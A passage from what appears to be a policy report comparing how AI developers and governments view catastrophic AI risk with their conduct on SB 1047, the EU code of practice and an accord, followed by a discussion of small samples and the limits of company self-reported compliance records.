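| Meta | Mixed | Opposed SB 1047; refused the code; disclosed a test incident; signed the accord |
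| Nvidia | None by 2030, according to Huang | Does not appear on the code's list; signed the 2023 commitments and the accord |
| US government | A hoax, according to Trump, who still allows for guardrails | Rejects international limits; obtained the accord and its deadlines |
| Chinese government | Acknowledged in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration | Proposes cooperation; has accepted no limit on its own developers |

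Companies whose leaders call the risk serious seem more likely to sign the safety chapter of the EU code. All four of them signed it, while the other two, Meta and Nvidia, did not. But six companies is a very small sample, and Meta's downloadable models and Nvidia's chip business could explain the difference instead. Belief is less closely related to the other conduct in the table. OpenAI and Google opposed a law meant to address a danger they acknowledge, and the company that most firmly doubts the danger signed the same accord as the most worried one.

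The records are also short. By early December, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the AI Office had held its powers for four. Most information about compliance comes from the companies themselves, which probably distorts the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI run many agents, test them heavily and publish some of what goes wrong, so the public hears about their failures. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary could run fewer tests and truthfully report that it found no problems. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build its own capacity to check such claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.
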